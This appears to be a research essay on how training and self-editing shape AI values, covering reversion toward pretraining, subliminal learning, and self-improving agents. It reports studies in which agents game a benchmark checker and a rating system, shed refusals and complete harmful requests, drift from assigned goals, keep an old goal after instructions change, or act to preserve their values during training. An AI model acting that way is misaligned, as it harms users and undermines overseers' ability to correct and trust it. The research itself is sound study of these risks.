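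A program that gives the next word a probability of p can store that word in −log₂ p bits. A word with a probability of 50% takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 10% takes about 3.3. Better predictions make files shorter, so training a model to predict text is equivalent to training it to compress text. A model of limited size can't keep every useful pattern. Suppose one pattern saves 1 bit on each of a million pages of pretraining text, for a total of a million bits, and another saves 100 bits on each of a thousand pages of safety examples, for a total of 100,000. If new material forces out one of these patterns, the model will compress the text better if it loses the safety pattern.

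Ji and colleagues compare this to a government that invests in a big city before the villages, because that is where investment brings the largest total return. Their theorem describes a model trained on a large dataset, a much smaller one, and a slight disturbance from a third. Under certain assumptions about how the data are distributed, the damage to each of the first two is inversely proportional to its size:

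size of pretraining data × loss of fit to it ≈ size of alignment data × loss of fit to it

If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, a disturbance that worsens the fit to the pretraining data by 0.001 worsens the fit to the alignment data by about 1. The same equation describes two springs joined end to end, where a pull stretches the weak spring a lot and the stiff one hardly at all.

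The theorem treats the model as compressing all three datasets together, but developers train the model on them one after another. A network trained on new text with none of the old mixed in can forget the old text, no matter how much of it there was. In Tice and colleagues' models, the effect of documents seen late in training shows that order matters as well as quantity, so the spring equation can be only part of the explanation.

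Ji and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. They fine-tuned three Llama models on one third of a dataset at a time and saved a copy after each third. Then they trained later copies on answers written by earlier ones, and earlier copies on answers written by later ones. Going back was easier in all 27 comparisons, meaning the model ended up with a lower loss, which measures how badly it predicts the text. In one comparison the loss was 0.159 going back and 0.202 going forward, and in the closest it was 0.1719 and 0.1721. But the two directions used different texts. If earlier copies write more predictable answers, any model will have a lower loss on them, whether or not it tends to return to its earlier behavior.

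For the other test, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on a larger number of positive reviews wrote more positively at first, but they became negative faster during the later training and ended up more negative than the others. This is hard to explain if each example just moves a model a fixed distance in one direction, since the model with the most positive examples should then stay the most positive. The same happened with safe and unsafe conversations. Larger models and models with more pretraining lost the first behavior faster.

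Yet training on negative reviews teaches a model to write negatively, so its decline isn't necessarily a return to its old behavior. Ji and colleagues point out that the curve drops steeply and then flattens, as expected if the model stops changing once it is near its old behavior. The curve could also flatten because the model has already learned most of what the reviews can teach. Training on neutral text would be a cleaner test. Other researchers have provided some evidence of this kind by showing that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

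Zhang and colleagues provide another rough check on whether training on bad advice merely returns a model to its earlier behavior. If it did, an emergently misaligned model should behave like the same model before post-training. On their two larger sets of questions, the typical harmlessness of the two models differed clearly in 10 of 12 comparisons. Questions on which one model scored worse tended to be ones on which the other did too, but the average correlation was only about 0.3. Some of the old behavior seems to return, but a good deal of the misaligned model's behavior seems to come from the bad advice.

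Everything that persists in these experiments came from data. Reversion to pretraining is therefore good evidence that values come from data, and evidence that new data won't outweigh those values when the new data are a tiny fraction of what came before. We can't infer from it what would happen to an agent that kept learning until its later experience was as large as its pretraining.

Some models have also acted to keep their existing values during training, though this varies between models. Elasticity does not require such action. A model could revert without having any view about its own values, so reversion alone is no evidence of goal preservation.

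### The same data in different models

Chan drew on older experiments with small networks to question whether data completely determines a model's values. If it did, two models that learned from the same data would always end up alike. McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, on the same examples, varying only chance factors such as the order of the examples. The copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new questions of the same kind. But on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", some copies were always wrong and the best was right 66.2% of the time.

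Similarly, the two network designs that learned clock-face addition used very different numbers of frequencies. Even copies of the transformer differed, and the order of the data can't have been the cause because each copy saw the complete dataset at every step. In these experiments, the network's design or chance determined what the training data left open, such as how to treat word order or which frequencies to use. It is unclear whether training data leaves values open in the same way. Tice and colleagues note more recent work in which the training of language models varied surprisingly little with the random starting point.

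Subliminal learning is a more striking example, and this one involves preferences. Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then fine-tuned another copy of the model, the student, on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. The effect appeared in GPT-4o and some other models, but Cloud and colleagues could not find it when teacher and student had different starting weights.

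A made-up model with two weights shows how this might happen. Its liking for cats equals w₂, and the numbers it writes depend on w₁ + w₂. Teacher and student both start with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0. Raising the teacher's w₂ to 1 makes it like cats and also raises w₁ + w₂ to 1, which changes the numbers it writes. The student then learns to match those numbers. Both of its weights affect the numbers equally, so training raises each to 0.5, and the student acquires half of the teacher's liking for cats without reading anything about cats. In a student with different starting weights, the liking for cats might depend on a third weight that doesn't affect the numbers. That student could learn to match the teacher's numbers perfectly without any change in its liking for cats.

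Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for students that share the teacher's starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that, in real models, the trait depends on a single direction in their internal activity. Removing that direction while the teacher generated its numbers removed nearly all of the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the link between a preference and a pattern of numbers is practically random, so two networks will share it only if they start out very similar.

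Tang, Anand and Paulo tested that condition more finely in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026). They used Pythia, a family of small models with several versions that differ in their starting weights or in the order of their pretraining text. They also trained control students on numbers from teachers with no special preference. The table shows how many of the other students ended up with a stronger preference than every control, and the median increase among those that did.

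| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median increase in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A trait can therefore pass between models with different starting weights, though usually very weakly. This transfer happened in far more runs than would be expected by chance, and occasionally the increase in the trait was large. Many of the strongest cases came after so much training on numbers that the students had become worse at ordinary language.

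Subliminal learning seems to pose a real difficulty for the claim that an agent's next data matter more than its present state. The same list of numbers gives one model a new favourite animal and has almost no effect on another, so the list alone doesn't determine what a model will learn from it.

This is less of a problem for the claim that values come from data, because pretraining data helped build the structure in question. Shuffling the pretraining text reduced the median increase from 35.3 points to 6.0, even though the starting weights were identical. In OLMo, a second family of models, students that shared only the teacher's pretraining text picked up slightly more of its preference than students that shared only its starting weights. Tang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with versions of Pythia saved partway through pretraining. The effect was weak for much of pretraining,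 even between identical copies, and then rose sharply. Sharing the starting weights was evidently not enough until the models had learned a great deal from text.

In separate experiments, Tang and colleagues trained the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word. Pairs of identical models then had no consistent advantage, and preferences passed between most pairs of different models. But those probabilities included the names of animals, and preferences transferred much less when the researchers left the names out. The transfer was therefore closer to ordinary teaching than to learning from unrelated data.

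Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared in the models they studied when they trained all of the weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on and takes less computing power. Tang and colleagues, however, produced the effect by training all of the weights of a much smaller model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the instructions around the numbers. One student named the wolf in about 50% of its answers when it saw the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13% when it saw none. Its preference depended on context about as much as a shard is supposed to.

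The traits in these experiments are mostly trivial, but the mechanism complicates one of Pope's reasons for optimism, that people could inspect the data an AI collects. Someone who read the teacher's lists would find only numbers. To predict how the lists would affect a model trained on them, that person would need to know which model wrote them and how closely the two models resembled each other. The resemblance is closest when a model trains on its own text.

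## What happens to the goals of agents that edit their own memory, tools and code?

Many self-improving agents of 2026 keep the model's weights frozen and change only the harness around the model. After the model attempts some tasks, the same model or another one reads the record of those attempts and rewrites the harness. If the new version scores higher, the agent keeps it.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) points out that a test that accepts or rejects edits can only select among behaviors the frozen model already produces. On 52 software problems, the choice of model mattered most. In single runs, the full set of self-improvement methods raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one strong model and from 29 to 34 with another. Fine-tuning on bad advice seems to work similarly, by selecting among characters the model had already learned.

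### One edit from start to finish

*HarnessX* (2026) describes a system in which Claude Opus 4.6 edits another model's harness. In one run, the other model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to answer 103 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires several steps of searching. It got two tries at each question per round, and a correct answer on either try counted.

After a round, the editor condenses about 10 million tokens of records into a summary of what failed and why, about 10,000 tokens long. It works out which kinds of edit it hasn't tried, writes one or more new versions of the harness, and predicts which questions each will fix. It then reviews the new versions itself. Finally, a fixed program rejects any version that fails a question the agent had solved before.

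In round 10, the editor changed a tool, the prompt and some settings together. The score rose from 74.8% to 79.6%, a net gain of five questions, so the system kept the edit. Records examined in the next round showed that the tool had improved searching for most of the newly solved questions. The rest passed because their answers exploited regularities in the format the checker accepted. In round 12, the editor noticed this and restricted the tool to questions where a second search could check the result. The agent's best score, 83.5%, came in round 11, before the restriction, so it may include some unearned answers.

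In a run on customer service for a telephone company, the editor added a reminder to the agent's instructions in each of five rounds. Compliance with the company's rules rose from 89.5% to 100%, then slipped to 94.7% as later reminders clashed with earlier ones. A sixth reminder lowered it to 80.7%. The editor then replaced all the reminders with a structural change, and compliance recovered. This looks a little like Ngo's value systematization, although the reminders were procedural rules rather than values, and the editor had to replace them because the score was falling.

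The GAIA questions had the opposite effect on a harness for GPT-5.4. The score with a single harness peaked at 73.8% in round 4 and ended at 49.5%, because edits that helped with some questions hurt others. The final check didn't detect the decline because it was gradual and an agent needed only one success in two tries to pass. An agent that solves a question on 90% of its tries passes 99% of the time, and if an edit lowers the 90% to 70%, it still passes 91% of the time. When the system could keep several harnesses and send each question to the one with the best record on similar questions, the score ended at 87.4%. So a mixture of harnesses worked better than a single one when tasks made conflicting demands. All these scores come from the same questions the editor learned from, and they measure skill, so they are better evidence of how editing works than of what the agents valued.

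### What the score leaves out

A score for fixing bugs or pleasing customers usually doesn't measure whether the agent refuses harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents lose such safeguards as they improve themselves. They looked for "misevolution", meaning self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways, in agents that change their memory, workflow, weights or tools. The table gives their results for memory and workflow.

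| What the agent changed | What it did in the safety test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (coding agent) | Refused to write harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| | Completed the harmful request | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Memory (sales, service, medicine, finance) | Acted against the interests of users or owners | 0% | 71.8% |
| Workflow (coding agents) | Refused to write harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% |
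| | Completed the harmful request | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The first agent spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and wrote down strategies that had worked. When it had those notes, its refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points, but the share of harmful requests it completed rose by only 20. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded. This looks more like a weakened habit of refusing than a new interest in doing harm. Telling the agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself brought its refusal rate back up to 66.9%.

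For the second memory test, the researchers wrote the agents' past experiences themselves. In one case, a medical agent whose record showed success from reassuring people advised someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. The 71.8% is an average over models and measures how readily they follow a misleading record. It doesn't measure how often an agent would build up such a record by itself.

In a simulation of customer service, one agent behaved safely for more than 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. That one lucky refund had a lasting effect on the agent, much as the first step down the left path did on the greedy learner.

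The workflow result can be explained without any change in what the agent pursues. The agent started by writing one answer, and after 20 rounds of optimization it was writing three and choosing among them, favouring more detailed answers. More detail improves the answers to most coding requests, but when the request is for malicious software, the most detailed answer may also be the most dangerous.

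Agents that retrained their own weights also became less safe, even though the tasks they set themselves contained nothing explicitly harmful. Shao and colleagues followed two models for 200 training steps and found that their safety declined gradually. Extra safety training raised one retrained model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before retraining.

The tool results are different because an agent that overlooks a security hole has been careless or unskilled, and its goals may not have changed. Across eight models, agents that wrote a tool for one task and then reused it on a riskier one did something unsafe in 65.5% of cases on average. When six models had to turn outside code into tools, the best model refused only 7.3% of the samples with hidden malicious parts, but a reminder to check for safety raised this to 69%.

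None of these agents seems to have become more far-sighted. If anything, the one that gave refunds became less so, since it spent its owner's money to get a good rating right away.

### Drift within a single long task

An agent's record of its own actions can also change what it does during one task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, asked four models from 2024 to manage a simulated stock portfolio. The instructions gave each agent one goal, either to maximize profit or minimize carbon emissions. Each agent then received news stories and emails that favored the other goal but contained no order to switch.

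The researchers measured drift by comparing the share of its budget that an agent put into the right stocks with and without the pressure. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, gave a drift score of 0.2. All four models drifted. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably. Some of the original drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, because a manager told to seek profit might still think emissions matter.

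Drift was also worse when agents had spent longer pursuing the other goal as a temporary step, such as making money until the fund was large enough to concentrate on emissions. Of these results, this is the closest to a means turning into an end, which is one way an agent could acquire a new long-term goal. But the agents also became more prone to repeat earlier patterns as their records grew. An agent that had bought oil stocks 30 times might buy them again without wanting profit for its own sake.

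In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift in newer models over 30 steps of the original test, unlike in GPT-4o mini, an older model they included for comparison. They then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the assigned goal. Models that reasoned before acting resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. In a longer test with a planned change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did so. Other models often invested new money correctly but left existing investments unchanged.

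The researchers also changed an agent's instructions from profit to emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the agents departed from their current instructions, but the old goal also survived an attempt to replace it. In both experiments the models continued the behavior in the record. With reasoning, Sonnet switched to the new goal.

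A self-improving agent constantly takes over from earlier versions of itself, and their notes could have the same effect as the drifting agent's record. The strength of that effect is hard to predict. When Menon and colleagues repeated their tests in a simulated emergency room, the influence of an inherited record depended heavily on the setting.

### Agents that rewrite their own values

Two studies from November 2026 let agents edit written statements of their values. In the first, *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026), Claude Opus 5 was asked to improve programs over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes each. Only the code, notes and instructions carried over from one session to the next. The instructions included a short value statement, which came in different versions. The "openness" version told the agent to prefer bold changes to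 small, safe ones, and the "conservation" version expressed the opposite outlook.

While the statements stayed fixed, they had lasting effects. On a contest problem about drawing a polygon, every conservation agent ended with a program that searched column by column, and every openness agent ended with a more general method. Each session built on earlier code, so the agents' programs grew less alike over time. In this way, a value can persist through what an agent has built.

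The researchers then let the agents revise their values, but not their safety rules, in every session. The table shows the average contest scores over ten runs.

| Starting statement | Values fixed | Agent could revise values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The gap between the best and worst averages across all six starting statements shrank from about 60,000 points to about 20,000. Most of the revised statements had become specific to the polygon problem, and they were usually several times their original length.

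The idea that agents edit their values towards whatever raises the score could explain why the conservation agents improved, but not why the openness agents got worse. Perhaps each statement lost its influence as advice about polygons accumulated around it, and the agents returned to the model's ordinary way of working. Chance might also explain a little of the narrowing, because openness and conservation started out highest and lowest. Whatever the cause, the agents did little to preserve the outlook they started with. They may never have treated it as their own, since a line in an instruction file about how to write code is very different from a value like kindness.

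In the other study, *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) removed the outside score. Six models started with no standing instructions and could write their own, test them in conversations and stop at any time. Stroganov asked the model to become better in some runs and happier in others, and set no goal in the rest. Both Claude models stopped in every run, usually after a few versions of their instructions. GPT-4o stopped in one run out of nine, and Stroganov extended another of its runs to 101 versions.

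Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in all six models' writing, even after many revisions, but the wording was much less stable. GPT-4o repeatedly replaced one set of grand adjectives with another. When asked to improve, Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly gave itself new characters, including "Strategic Thought Partner" and "Insight Engine".

Much of this rewriting changed little. In a blind test of 20 of GPT-4o's revisions, the judge could not reliably tell in any of the cases whether the old or new instructions produced the better answer. For GPT-5.1, the older instructions won eight comparisons and the newer ones three, with seven undecided. Each model judged its own answers, so it might have missed some differences. Without a score, the edits had no common direction and varied mostly by model.

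The same model, with frozen weights, wrote every version, which explains the recurring honesty and curiosity more simply than goal preservation does. A better test of goal preservation would start with an unusual value that the model wouldn't have written for itself, and check whether it survived 20 revisions. Liang and colleagues ran a similar test, and the values they supplied lost much of their effect.

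### From accidental to deliberate change

These experiments give little support to the idea that self-editing makes goals more long-term, but most of them could hardly have detected such a change. They measured refusals, ratings, investments and the quality of code. The systems that kept edits for raising a score judged each edit on tasks the agent could finish within a round, so caring about next year would not have raised an agent's score. A score based on the results of year-long projects might select for very different edits. Under the existing scores, agents fairly reliably lost behaviors that weren't measured, such as refusing harmful requests.

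An agent that edits its values on purpose must predict how each edit will change what it later pursues. The coding agent was writing down ways to fix bugs, and nothing suggests it foresaw that this would affect its refusals. In the terms of the theorems on self-modifying agents, it was closer to an "ignorant" agent than a "realistic" one. Its lost refusals are therefore weak evidence against the claim that an agent with foresight would guard its goals.

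People also still control much of the process. They choose the tests and direct the AI systems that help build new models. In the contest experiment, they put the safety rules out of the agent's reach.

The results are more relevant to agents that don't yet have such foresight. Turner's story about diamonds depends on the agent learning to protect its values before they change. The coding agent's refusals fell by nearly half after three rounds of notes about software. If other values are as easy to lose, an agent's values might already have changed by the time it learns to protect them.
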